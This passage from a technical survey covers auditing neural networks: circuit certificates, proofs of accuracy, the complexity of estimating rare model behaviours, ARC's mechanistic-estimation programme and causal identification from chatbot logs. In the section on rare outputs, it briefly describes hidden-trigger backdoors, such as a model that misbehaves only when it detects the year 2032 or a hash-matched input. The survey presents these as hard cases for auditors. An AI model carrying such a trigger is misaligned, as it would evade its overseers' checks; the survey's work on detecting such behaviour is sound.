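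The certificates cover single layers, so they don't yet prove that an explanation of the whole model is right. To link them, the verifier would have to prove that every output of one block falls inside the box of inputs certified for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the box was about five times too small.

### A guarantee about the dataset

*Certified Circuits* offers a much cheaper guarantee about a different risk, that a slightly different dataset would have led to a different circuit. It can be added to any method of finding circuits:

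1. Make 1,000 copies of the dataset, deleting each example from each copy with a fixed probability p.
2. Find a circuit from each copy.
3. Keep the components that appear in more than a share τ of the circuits, and leave out those that appear only some of the time.

The components the method keeps would, with 99.9 per cent confidence, stay in the circuit after up to r additions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset. Here r is log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down, and p is the fraction of examples the method deletes each time. The main experiments on images used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1. To tolerate five changes with the same τ, the method would have to delete about 89 per cent of the examples each time, so it needs a large dataset.

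The procedure reuses calculations, so it takes only about 2.4 times as long as finding one circuit. On three language tasks, the circuits it produced for GPT-2 small had 38 to 75 per cent fewer edges than those from EAP-ig alone and were just as accurate.

But a stable circuit may be unfaithful to the model. For example, a method that ignored the dataset and always returned the same arbitrary circuit would get a perfect certificate. The image experiments also measure whether a circuit recognises its own class of object, not whether it agrees with the model. On one collection of difficult photographs, the certified circuits were right 94 per cent of the time and the full model 7 per cent. The circuits must therefore have disagreed with the model on at least 87 per cent of the photographs, so they describe its behaviour poorly. Hadad and colleagues' guarantee does compare the circuit with the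 model, but only near chosen inputs.

### Explanations that shorten proofs

An explanation can also reduce the computation a proof needs. An auditor using brute force would have to run the three-neuron network a million times to prove that it outputs the larger of two whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. An auditor who knows that the network adds half the sum of the two numbers to half the gap between them needs only two cases, x1 ≥ x2 and x1 < x2, and the proof then covers all positive numbers.

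In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use proofs to measure how well a model is understood. They prove lower bounds on the model's accuracy and compare how much computation each proof takes with how close its bound comes to the true accuracy. Running the model on every input gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding, but it takes the most computation. Proving only that accuracy is at least zero takes none. An explanation that captures the model's mechanism should allow a proof that takes little computation and gives a bound close to the true accuracy.

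Researchers have tested such proofs on small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers. With four numbers and 64 possible values for each, checking every input takes about 17 million runs. The models work roughly by attending to the largest number and copying it, so a proof can check the attention and the copying separately. The work for one such proof grows with the cube of the number of values, and 64 cubed is 262,144. Across 102 proof strategies and models trained from 151 random starting points, shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

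The main difficulty was that the explanation left out many small, seemingly patternless irregularities in the trained weights. A short proof has to assume that the errors they cause all go in the worst direction at once. A hundred independent errors of up to 0.01 each usually add up to less than about 0.1, because many cancel out, but the proof has to allow for a total of 1. These allowances compound over several layers, and the guaranteed accuracy can fall far below the model's real accuracy.

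In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2025), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied the same test to networks that had learned to combine reorderings of five objects. Their explanation led to a proof that ran three times faster than brute force and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. Explanations from earlier research on the same task gave no useful guarantee.

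## How hard is it to estimate how often a model will do something?

An auditor may be satisfied to know that a model misbehaves rarely enough. This requires a probability rather than a proof, which would have to cover every input in a region, including inputs that nobody will ever send. Computing probabilities in a causal graph is an old problem called probabilistic inference. It can be easy or intractable, depending on how rare the event is and what kind of accuracy the auditor wants.

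### A neural network with random inputs

A Bayesian network is a graph without loops in which each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every setting of its parents. Inference means using the network to compute the probability of an event, often given an observation, such as the probability of lung cancer given a cloudy X-ray.

*The Complexity of Bayesian Networks Specified by Propositional and Relational Languages* (Cozman and Mauá, 2016) shows how to move all the randomness in such a graph into independent coin flips, so that fixed logical rules determine every other variable. In the paper's example, Y is true with probability 1/3, and X is true with probability 7/10 if Y is true and 1/5 if Y is false. The same effect can be achieved with two extra coins that come up true with probabilities 7/10 and 1/5. X copies the first coin if Y is true and the second if Y is false.

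A neural network with random inputs already has this form, since its weights fix everything else. Take four people, numbered 1 to 4, whose friendships (12, 23, 34 and 41) form a square. The network has an input xi for each person, which is 1 if that person is chosen and 0 otherwise. It has a neuron ReLU(1 − xi − xj) for each friendship, and an output neuron ReLU(1 − total), where total is the sum of the friendship neurons' outputs. A friendship neuron outputs 1 if neither person is chosen and 0 otherwise, so the network outputs 1 exactly when the chosen people form a vertex cover, a set that includes at least one person from every friendship. Seven of the 16 possible choices are vertex covers, so if fair coin flips set the inputs, the network outputs 1 with probability 7/16.

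For n people, multiplying this probability by 2^n gives the number of vertex covers, so computing the exact frequency is at least as hard as counting the covers. Finding a cover is trivial when its size doesn't matter, because choosing everybody works, but counting the covers is #P-complete. *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (Roth, 1993) proves that counting solutions is intractable even for very restricted formulas, including those with no "not". For most of these formulas, even approximating the number is intractable.

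A network can also encode a general formula so that it outputs 1 with a probability above zero exactly when the formula has a solution. Cooper used essentially this idea in 1990 to prove that exact inference is NP-hard, as Huggins explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2013).

### What sampling can settle

An auditor who doesn't need the exact frequency can run the model on random inputs and count. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a number of runs that keeps the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ:

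ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

About 18,400 runs are enough to estimate how often a model does something to within 0.01, with 95 per cent confidence. This number is the same for a network of three neurons and for one with 70 billion weights, as long as the auditor can draw inputs from the right source, although each run of a larger model takes more computation.

| What the auditor wants to know | Runs |
|---|---|
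| A frequency to within 0.01, with 95% confidence | 18,400 |
| A frequency to within 0.001, with 95% confidence | 1.84 million |
| That a behaviour is rarer than one in a million, with 95% confidence, if it never occurs in the test | 3 million |
| The frequency of a one-in-a-million behaviour to within about 10% | 100 million |
| How often A happens when B does, to within 0.01, if B is a one-in-a-million event | 18.4 billion |

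The behaviour must not appear in any of the 3 million runs in the third row. If its true frequency were one in a million, the chance of not seeing it in that many runs would be about 5 per cent. In 100 million runs it would occur about 100 times, typically give or take 10. To estimate the frequency to within 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the auditor would need nearly 400 million runs.

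Rare behaviours matter because people use models so much. If a service handled a billion conversations a day, a one-in-a-million behaviour would occur about a thousand times a day. The behaviour could also become much more common if users started sending different kinds of input.

### Where sampling breaks down

Kwisthout's paper *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. An absolute guarantee keeps the estimate within a fixed distance of the true probability, such as 0.01, while a relative guarantee keeps it within a fixed percentage of the true probability, however small that is. If a behaviour occurs one time in a million, an estimate of zero is within 0.01 of the true probability but has a relative error of 100%.

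Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee an estimate within a fixed factor of the true probability for every network, even if that factor is 1,000. Such an estimate would be zero exactly when the true probability is zero, so it would reveal whether a formula encoded in the network has a solution. An auditor also can't always work out in advance how many runs are enough. Dagum and Chavez (1993) point out in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* that the required number is finite only if the probability is nonzero, and that deciding whether it is nonzero is NP-hard.

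Conditional questions are even harder. For example, an auditor may want to know how often the user claimed to be a security researcher in conversations where the model wrote malware. In 1993, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that, unless P = NP, no fast method can always answer such questions with an absolute error below 1/2. Always answering "one half" already keeps the error to 1/2 or less. According to Kwisthout, their proof works even when only one variable is observed and each variable has at most three arrows into it.

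A small construction shows where the difficulty comes from. Take any logical formula and build a network with an alarm that goes off in two situations:

- A switch is on, and the other inputs satisfy the formula.
- The switch is off, and all the other inputs are 1, including ten extra inputs that the formula ignores.

Suppose the inputs are fair coin flips and the alarm has gone off. If the formula has no solution, the switch must be off. If it has even one solution, that solution can occur with any of 1,024 settings of the extra inputs, so the switch is on with probability at least 1,024/1,025. An estimate within 0.49 of the true probability would therefore show whether the formula has a solution.

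Sampling fails here because the alarm may almost never go off. An auditor who wants to know what happens when it goes off has to discard every run in which it doesn't. If it goes off in one run out of ten, 184,000 runs are enough to estimate the answer to within 0.01.

### Graphs in which inference is fast

Exact inference is fast on graphs that are close to being trees. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from a tree, and Richardson, Halpern and De Sa (2023), in *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs*, note that, under widely believed assumptions, every family of graphs with fast exact inference has bounded treewidth. Neural networks are far from being trees. If a neuron receives input from all 768 neurons in the previous layer, the treewidth is at least 768, and the standard methods take time exponential in the treewidth.

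Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference*, found a different exception, which depends on the probabilities instead of the shape of the graph. It uses a ratio for each value of each variable, which is the highest probability that any setting of the variable's parents gives that value, divided by the lowest. If an X-ray is cloudy with probability 0.9 in people with cancer and 0.1 in people without, the ratio is 9. When all these ratios are moderate and there are few observed variables, their randomised algorithm quickly gives an answer with a guarantee on its relative error.

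A neuron is the worst possible case for this method. Its inputs determine its activation, so a value has probability 1 under some inputs and 0 under others, and the ratio is infinite. Huggins concludes more generally that inference is tractable while variables are "really random" and becomes hard when they are nearly deterministic. Language models choose their words at random, but the ratio can still be very large because the same word can be almost certain after one sentence and practically impossible after another.

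### Rare outputs of small language models

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, have tried to estimate probabilities too small for sampling. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes experiments that Hilton and Gabriel Wu ran on transformers with one to four layers and roughly a million parameters. They estimated how often a model would rank one particular word, such as "tree", as the most likely next word, and chose words for which this happened on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. Each estimation method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. The researchers ran a billion samples to find the true frequencies.

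Two of the methods used importance sampling, which makes the event more common and then corrects the estimate to account for this. Suppose a behaviour occurs only after a word that appears in one input in a million. An auditor can put the word into half the inputs and give each occurrence of the behaviour a weight of 1/500,000. A thousand runs are then enough for a good estimate. The auditor usually doesn't know the word, so Wu and Hilton used gradients to find words that pushed the model towards the target.

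Another method splits each run's activations in the model's last hidden layer into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 100,000 runs give 10 billion artificial ones. A sorting trick makes it unnecessary to go through them all. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently.

Importance sampling did best. Recombining activations came next, ahead of both plain sampling and a method that fitted a bell curve to the activations. The importance sampling methods use gradients, which an outside auditor with black-box access wouldn't have, although Hilton describes the result as a lead for black-box methods over white-box ones. The recombination method uses only the last layer, so the comparison provides little evidence about what a thorough analysis of the internals could achieve.

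Hilton expects searches for a triggering input to fail in the worst case. A model might misbehave only when it detects that the year is 2032, and faked newspapers might not trigger the misbehaviour. Or the trigger might be an input that a cryptographic hash function turns into a long string of zeros. Nobody knows a fast way to find such an input, although checking one is quick. The weights would still contain the branch that checks for the trigger.

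### Estimating without samples

ARC's current programme tries to compute such frequencies from the weights, an approach it calls mechanistic estimation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a model's output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the model's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is their product, 10^-18. Observing a catastrophe by sampling would take about 10^18 runs, but roughly estimating the three separate probabilities takes only about 3 million.

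An estimate is mechanistic if it doesn't assume that unseen cases resemble the ones already seen. Suppose the structure analysed so far suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all of 100 random inputs of n bits each. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic method would estimate 100/2^n, because it would count the 100 observed outputs but still estimate an average of 0 for the remaining inputs until it had an explanation for the pattern. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", though.

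The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that mechanistic methods can always do at least as well as sampling. For every network architecture there should be an estimator, and for every setting of the weights a piece of advice, such that for every error level ε:

- The estimator takes at most a constant factor longer than 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its squared error is on average at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what 1/ε² random samples achieve.
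- It is mechanistic.

The advice describes the network's structure and can be about as long as the list of weights. For example, the advice might be that only the first 10 of 100 input bits affect the output. The estimator could then run the network on all 1,024 settings of those bits and find the exact average. To keep the advice from just containing the answer, ARC splits the input into a context and a random part, and asks for good estimates on average over many contexts.

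ARC expects the advice to be a formal object that may be as incomprehensible as the network itself. People do not need to be able to read it, which sets the programme apart from most interpretability research.

The principle alone does not guarantee any improvement over sampling for rare events. The variance of a one-in-a-million event is about one in a million, so an estimator that only matched sampling would still need the equivalent of 100 million runs to get within 10 per cent. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will greatly outperform sampling on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones.

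The principle also requires only that good advice exists. A second version adds that some procedure can find the advice by watching the network's training, using at most a constant multiple of the compute used for training. ARC has the procedure watch training partly because most cryptographers believe in a kind of obfuscation that would hide everything about a program except its input-output behaviour. Analysing the finished weights of a network obfuscated in this way would be hopeless. An outside auditor usually arrives after training, and would have to trust whoever produced the advice. ARC doesn't require the estimator to check the advice, and suggests that checking would multiply the running time by the number of weights.

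### Wide random networks

The programme's clearest success so far is with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of individual multilayer perceptrons whose weights and inputs are drawn at random from Gaussian distributions (bell curves). The average is over the inputs, with each network's weights held fixed.

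For example, we can calculate the average output of the three-neuron network without running it on any input. The network adds ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2 − x1) and ReLU(x1 + x2) and halves the result. Let x1 and x2 be independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each ReLU's input is then Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2, so each ReLU's output averages 1/√π, or about 0.564. The network's output therefore averages ½ × 3 × 0.564, or about 0.846.

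In a deeper network, the totals in later layers are no longer exactly Gaussian, and they depend on one another. Wu and colleagues therefore carry a summary of the activations from layer to layer. The summary consists of cumulants, which are the means, the variances and covariances, and higher-order terms that measure how far the distribution is from a Gaussian:

1. The algorithm starts from the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly.
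2. At each set of weights, it combines the cumulants according to the weights.
3. At each ReLU, it approximates the function by a polynomial, which allows it to estimate the new cumulants from the old ones.
4. At the output, it reports the mean.

Keeping only cumulants up to some order K makes the calculation manageable. In a wide random network, each total is the sum of many small, nearly independent contributions, so it is close to Gaussian and the neglected terms are small. For a network of width n, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K. Terms that involve the same neuron more than once need special treatment, because a neuron's own variance doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. When Wu and colleagues left out this treatment, the error stopped falling with width.

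For a fixed number of layers, sampling takes on the order of n²/ε² steps to reach an error of ε, and the paper's best algorithm takes n/ε². The proof applies when ε is at most on the order of 1/n and the activation functions are polynomials, but the experiments used ReLU. For the same number of arithmetic operations at a width of 256, the improved versions of the algorithm had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons don't measure running time, most of which the current code spends on minor operations.

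The algorithm's advantage was large for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a total exceeded 3, and gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Its typical error was below 30 per cent for events with a probability of about one in 570,000. Sampling would need about 6 million runs to match that. The algorithm beat every other method they tried down to probabilities of nearly one in 57 million.

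The theorem doesn't contradict the hardness of inference, because it concerns the average over random weights, which almost never encode a difficult formula. Random weights don't encode useful behaviour either, and training changes them in ways that the Gaussian approximation doesn't capture. When Wu and colleagues used the algorithm's estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may have become less reliable as the weights stopped being random. Extending the method to trained networks would probably require information about the training process, as the role of advice in the matching sampling principle implies.

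### Does every surprising behaviour have an explanation?

A low error rate is surprising in a neural network, since almost no random network has one. ARC's programme depends on low error rates having a structural reason. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a more general principle, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if 11 per cent of the digits of π were threes, people would expect an explanation.

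ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, logical circuits that never send two different inputs to the same output. Each circuit takes and returns 3n bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

This would be an extraordinary coincidence for a circuit that scrambles its input at random. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. The chance that none of them does is about e^-1024, or 10^-445. But a circuit that flips every bit has the property because zeros at the end become ones.

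The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time checker, which receives a circuit and a string of advice, such that:

- for every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes the checker accept;
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no advice makes it accept.

The advice can be weaker than a proof because the checker doesn't have to be right about every circuit. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n. Only 2^n different inputs to the scrambled part end in n zeros, and the chance that none of them gives an output ending in n zeros is about 37 per cent. Pointing out the untouched bits makes the property unsurprising without proving that the circuit has it, so the checker would have to accept this as an explanation.

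This tolerance matters because deciding whether a circuit has the property is coNP-hard. If the checker had to reject all circuits without the property instead of 99 per cent of random ones, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists think is false.

To refute the conjecture, someone would have to show that every fast checker fails, either by rejecting all short advice for some circuit that has the property or by accepting too many random circuits. An unconditional refutation would be a major result because the conjecture is true if NP = coNP, so refuting it would prove that NP ≠ coNP and therefore that P ≠ NP. A refutation that relied on a standard cryptographic assumption would be more realistic. ARC writes that a refutation might cause it to lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and to change direction, unless the problem was in the conjecture's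 wording. It also suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics.

Even if the conjecture is true, the programme could fail. Short advice might exist but be too hard to find, and a fact about circuits with one unusual property doesn't directly give an estimate for a language model. David Matolcsi raises doubts about the programme in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. A later overview by an ARC researcher, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, notes that much of what is now central to the work came after that critique, but acknowledges that ARC has spent little time on realistic inputs, such as questions to a chatbot, which don't follow a known formula. ARC also has no general way to encode structure as advice. According to the overview, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of such an encoding, and continued failure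 to find one would be "a huge red flag".

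## When can the effect of an intervention be worked out without performing it?

Observed frequencies describe how a model behaves without intervention. An auditor may also want to know how the model would behave if something were changed, but may be unable to make the change. For example, the researchers who investigated the break-in at Hugging Face could not query the main model involved. Causal inference gives exact conditions under which records of past behaviour are enough to work out the effect of a change without making it.

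### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. For a chatbot that refuses some prompts, they might be:

- Seeing: how often does it refuse prompts that mention a hacking tool?
- Doing: how often would it refuse if every prompt mentioned one?
- Imagining: it refused this prompt, which mentioned a hacking tool. Would it have refused the same prompt without the mention?

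If x is the mention and y is a refusal, the answer to the first question is P(y | x) and to the second is P(y | do(x)), where "do" stands for an intervention. Third-level questions are called counterfactual.

Knowing the answers at one level of the causal hierarchy usually isn't enough to determine the answers at the next. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) gives the example of smoking and lung cancer, which would be correlated whether smoking caused cancer or a gene caused both. To work out the effect of an intervention from observational data, an auditor needs assumptions, usually in the form of a causal graph. An effect is identifiable if it is the same in every causal model that fits the graph and the observed data.

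### An effect computed from logs alone

Imagine a chatbot with a filter that checks whether each prompt mentions hacking tools and is right 80 per cent of the time. A separate component decides whether to refuse. It receives the filter's flag and the user's record of past violations, but not the prompt. An auditor has logs of whether each prompt mentions hacking tools (x), whether the filter flagged it (m) and whether the chatbot refused (y), but not the users' records.

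| Mentions a tool (x) | Flagged (m) | Share of prompts | Refused (y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 40% | 90% |
| Yes | No | 10% | 60% |
| No | Yes | 10% | 50% |
| No | No | 40% | 20% |

The chatbot refused 84 per cent of the prompts that mention a hacking tool and 26 per cent of the others, a gap of 58 points. But users with past violations may mention hacking tools more often, and the chatbot may refuse those users more often whatever they ask. If so, the gap is larger than the effect of mentioning a tool.

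If the logs included the users' records, z, the auditor could compare users with similar records and average the results. This is the back-door formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Adjusting for z is valid if z accounts for every common cause of x and y and includes nothing that x affects. For example, the table would arise if half the prompts came from past violators, who mentioned a tool 90 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for other users. The chance of refusal in this example is 15 per cent, plus 30 points if the prompt is flagged and 50 if the user has past violations. The chatbot would then refuse 89 per cent of violators' prompts that mention a tool and 71 per cent of those that don't. For other users, the figures would be 39 and 21 per cent. The gap is 18 points in both groups, so the mention raises the chance of refusal by 18 points, not by the 58-point difference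 seen across all prompts.

The auditor can get the same answer without the records, using the front-door formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

1. A mention raises the chance of a flag from 0.2 to 0.8. No hidden cause affects the flag, so this is a causal effect.
2. To find the effect of a flag on refusals, the auditor compares prompts with the same x and averages over x. The refusal rate is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7 with a flag and (0.6 + 0.2)/2 = 0.4 without one.
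3. If every prompt mentioned a tool, the refusal rate would be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64. If none did, it would be 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.46.

The difference is again 0.18. Mossé, Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?*, use the standard example, in which smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs. The formula depends on these assumptions:

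- The mention affects refusals only through the flag.
- The hidden causes of mentions and refusals don't directly affect the flag.
- Every combination of mention and flag occurs in the data, a condition called positivity.

The design of this chatbot guarantees the first assumption, because the component that refuses never sees the prompt. A language model that read the prompt would probably violate this assumption, and the logs would not show the violation. The table would be the same if users' records made no difference and a mention directly added 40 points to the chance of refusal. The true effect would be 58 points, but the front-door formula would still give 18.

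If the auditor can exclude neither a hidden cause nor a direct effect, they can conclude from the logs only that the effect is between −21 and +79 points. Half the prompts contain a mention and half don't, and the auditor can't tell from the logs what the chatbot would have done if the mentions had been removed from the first half or added to the second.

### An algorithm that always settles the question

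The back-door and front-door formulas are two of many for calculating the effect of an intervention. *Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2006) presents the ID algorithm, which takes a causal graph and an intervention and returns a correct formula whenever one exists. Otherwise, it reports that the effect is not identifiable.

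*When does the ID algorithm fail?* (Shpitser, 2023) describes a modern version of the ID algorithm. As before, a double-headed arrow joins two variables that share a hidden cause, here x and y. The algorithm splits the effect into parts, in this example one for m and one for y. For each part, it tries to "fix" all the other variables one by one. Fixing a variable deletes every arrow that points into it. The algorithm can fix a variable only if no other variable is both downstream of it and joined to it by a chain of double-headed arrows.

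For the part about y, the algorithm can't fix x first, because y is downstream of x and shares a hidden cause with it. It can fix m, because m has no double-headed arrows. That deletes the arrow from x to m, so y is no longer downstream of x, and the algorithm can now fix x. The part about m also succeeds, and the two parts together give the front-door formula.

The algorithm is fast because it never has to undo a choice. Deleting arrows can't stop a variable from being fixable, so the algorithm can fix any currently fixable variable and still complete the task if that is possible at all. *What Should We Measure Next?* (Väänänen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that a decision takes on the order of n²(n + e) steps for n variables and e arrows. For 100 variables and 500 arrows, that is about 6 million steps.

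If the graph also has a direct arrow from x to y, the algorithm cannot continue after fixing m. The remaining structure is called a hedge and consists of two sets of variables, one inside the other, in this case {x, y} and {y}. Chains of double-headed arrows connect the variables within each set, both sets lead to the same final variables, which affect the outcome, and only the larger set contains a variable that the intervention changes. Whenever there is a hedge, two causal models exist that fit the graph and produce the same observations but give different effects for the intervention, so neither more logs nor more computing power can determine the effect.

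When the algorithm fails, it returns a pair of graphs that contains a hedge, which Väänänen and colleagues use to work out what to measure next. In the example with the direct arrow, the auditor could ask for the users' records, which would allow a back-door calculation, or measure whatever carries the direct effect, provided it shares no hidden causes with the other variables. Across more than 469 million unidentifiable cases with two to six variables, one extra measurement was always enough with two variables, but only 55 per cent of the time with six.

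### Deciding, evaluating and checking for consistency

Finding the formula takes little computation, but evaluating it may take a lot. A formula that sums over 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion terms. *The Hardness of Reasoning about Probabilities and Causality* (van der Zander, Bläser and Liśkiewicz, 2023) points out that the ID algorithm is fast only because it writes such sums with a summation sign. Writing them out in full would take exponential time.

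Real logs make the calculation easier, because a million entries contain at most a million different combinations of values, and all the other terms are zero. *Graph-based Complexity for Causal Effect by Empirical Plug-in* (Dechter, Raichev and colleagues, 2024) bounds the time for t entries and n variables by roughly n × h × tʰ × log t, where h is the formula's hypertree width, roughly the number of its probability tables that a program has to combine at once. With a million entries and 30 variables, the calculation takes about 600 million steps if h is 1, which is under a second at a billion steps per second. If h is 2, it takes two weeks. A fast calculation can still be inaccurate, because if a million entries are spread over a billion possible combinations, most of those combinations never occur in the log.

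Checking whether a set of causal statements can all be true is harder still. Suppose a developer reports that 10 per cent of logged prompts mentioned a hacking tool and got an answer, and that the chatbot would answer only 5 per cent of prompts if all of them mentioned one. These statements can't both be true, because the intervention would not change the prompts that already mention a tool, so the chatbot would still answer at least 10 per cent. Such conflicts are much harder to find among hundreds of statements about many variables.

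How hard depends on what the statements may contain. Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues (2024), in *From Probability to Counterfactuals*, filled the gaps that earlier research had left in this table, which were the third row and the last cell of the fourth. Each problem is complete for the class shown:

| Statements may use | Seeing | Doing | Imagining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of probabilities, written out | NP | NP | NP |
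| Sums and products, written out | ∃ℝ | ∃ℝ | ∃ℝ |
| Sums, with a summation sign | NP^PP | PSPACE | NEXPTIME |
| Sums and products, with a summation sign | succ-∃ℝ | succ-∃ℝ | succ-∃ℝ |

∃ℝ is the class of problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, and succ-∃ℝ is its counterpart for systems that may be exponentially longer than their descriptions. NP^PP is NP with an oracle for a kind of counting problem. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

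The difficulty rises with the level only in the third row. At the level of seeing, a summation sign lets a short statement count the solutions of a logical formula. Adding interventions lets a statement describe a game in which each move can depend on the earlier ones, which is typical of PSPACE problems. Counterfactual statements can compare several interventions under the same random conditions, and checking them may require the entire model, which can be exponentially large. The three classes in this row are widely conjectured to be different.

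The back-door and front-door formulas multiply probabilities, so statements that include them belong in the second or fourth row, where all three levels are equally hard. The general problem also includes many easy cases. For instance, Van der Zander and colleagues show that checking whether the front-door formula is valid for a given graph is a special case of checking whether a causal statement always holds.

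Ganian, Gründel and Wietheger (2025), in *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, found the first tractable cases for statements whose sums are written out and contain no products:

- At the level of seeing, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in two quantities together. One is the number of values each variable can take, and the other is the treewidth of a graph that joins variables appearing in the same probability. This does not extend to interventions.
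- At all three levels, it is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of variables and the number of values together, but not in either alone.

Neither result holds if the statements may multiply probabilities. The method for all three levels searches for a model in which one hidden variable determines the rule for every observed variable. Three yes-or-no variables in a known order have 128 possible combinations of rules, and six have about 9 × 10^18. An auditor could therefore expect the method to help with a handful of variables but not with the neurons of a network.

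### Counterfactuals in a fully known model

The consistency problem is hard partly because the model is unknown. *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (Han, Chen and Darwiche, 2022) covers the opposite case, in which every causal rule and every probability is known. A standard method for answering a counterfactual question is then to build a twin network, which has two copies of every variable that has a cause, one for the real world and one for the imagined world. Both worlds share the same random inputs. The observed values are fixed in the real world, the intervention is made in the imagined world, and the probability of the outcome is computed there.

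Han and colleagues prove that if the original graph has treewidth w, the twin network has treewidth at most 2w + 1. Standard inference methods take time exponential in the treewidth, so the time to answer a counterfactual query is at most about the square of the time for an ordinary query. With yes-or-no variables and a treewidth of 10, the largest table grows from 2,048 entries to at most about 4 million. The same bound holds for causal treewidth, which is often smaller because it accounts for deterministic rules.

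Computing counterfactuals is therefore tractable whenever ordinary inference is. But exact inference on a dense neural network with random inputs is already infeasible with these methods, so the theorem doesn't help there.

### How much information separates the levels?

*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures how many extra bits it takes to describe the answers at one level when those at the level below are known. In one construction, a coin flip sets a first variable, and 50 others copy it. Each of another 50 variables is 1 if the first variable and a chosen subset of the copies are all 1, and 0 otherwise. Without interventions, the 101 variables are always all 0 or all 1, regardless of the subsets chosen. Choosing the subsets means deciding which of 50 × 50 = 2,500 possible arrows to include, so for a typical choice it takes about 2,500 bits to specify what single interventions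 would do.

No amount of log data provides any of these bits. Setting one of the copies to zero reveals its arrows, because the variables that depend on that copy also become zero. Fifty such experiments are enough, and in the worst case every strategy needs at least fifty. In general, the gap can grow with the square of the number of variables.

If the causal graph is known, the effect of an intervention can be worked out from observational data as long as there are no hidden common causes and positivity holds. Neural networks generally violate positivity. For example, Y1 and Y2 are never both positive in the three-neuron network's normal runs, so logs of those runs would not include the state that patching Y2 created.

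Emadi also shows that even the results of every possible intervention can leave counterfactuals undetermined. For example, two chatbots might each answer yes or no by flipping a coin. The first says yes on heads and no on tails. The second follows the same rule but reverses it if the prompt mentions a hacking tool. Both say yes half the time in every experiment. But when a prompt does mention the tool, removing the mention would have changed only the second chatbot's answer, given the same coin flip.

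### What changes when the auditor can intervene

Most of these difficulties disappear for an auditor who can run the model. With black-box access, the auditor can test the effect of a mention by adding it to some prompts, removing it from others and comparing the refusals. With white-box access, the auditor can also intervene on any activation, and each intervention on a given input takes one more run. The auditor needs neither front-door assumptions nor positivity, because the weights determine what the network does even in states it never reaches by itself.

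An auditor can also answer counterfactual questions about a language model by running it. The model's only hidden causes are the random numbers it uses to choose words, so an auditor who has recorded them can change the prompt and rerun the model with the same numbers. One such run would distinguish the two coin-flipping chatbots.

Identification is still useful when the auditor has only logs, or when the effect passes through something that nobody can rerun, such as the people who used the model. For effects inside the network, the hard part is choosing which components to ablate. Each ablation takes one run, but the number of possible ablations grows exponentially with the number of components. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding the smallest set of components whose ablation changes a given output is NP-hard.

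## Can the variables a model computes with be recovered, and are they unique?

An auditor has to decide what counts as a component before choosing which ones to ablate. The hardness theorems of Adolfi and colleagues treat single neurons as the components, but a neuron in a trained network often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers have proposed other variables, such as directions in a layer's activations or the steps of an algorithm. To rely on these variables, an auditor needs a practical way to find them and some assurance that another auditor would find the same ones.

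### More features than neurons

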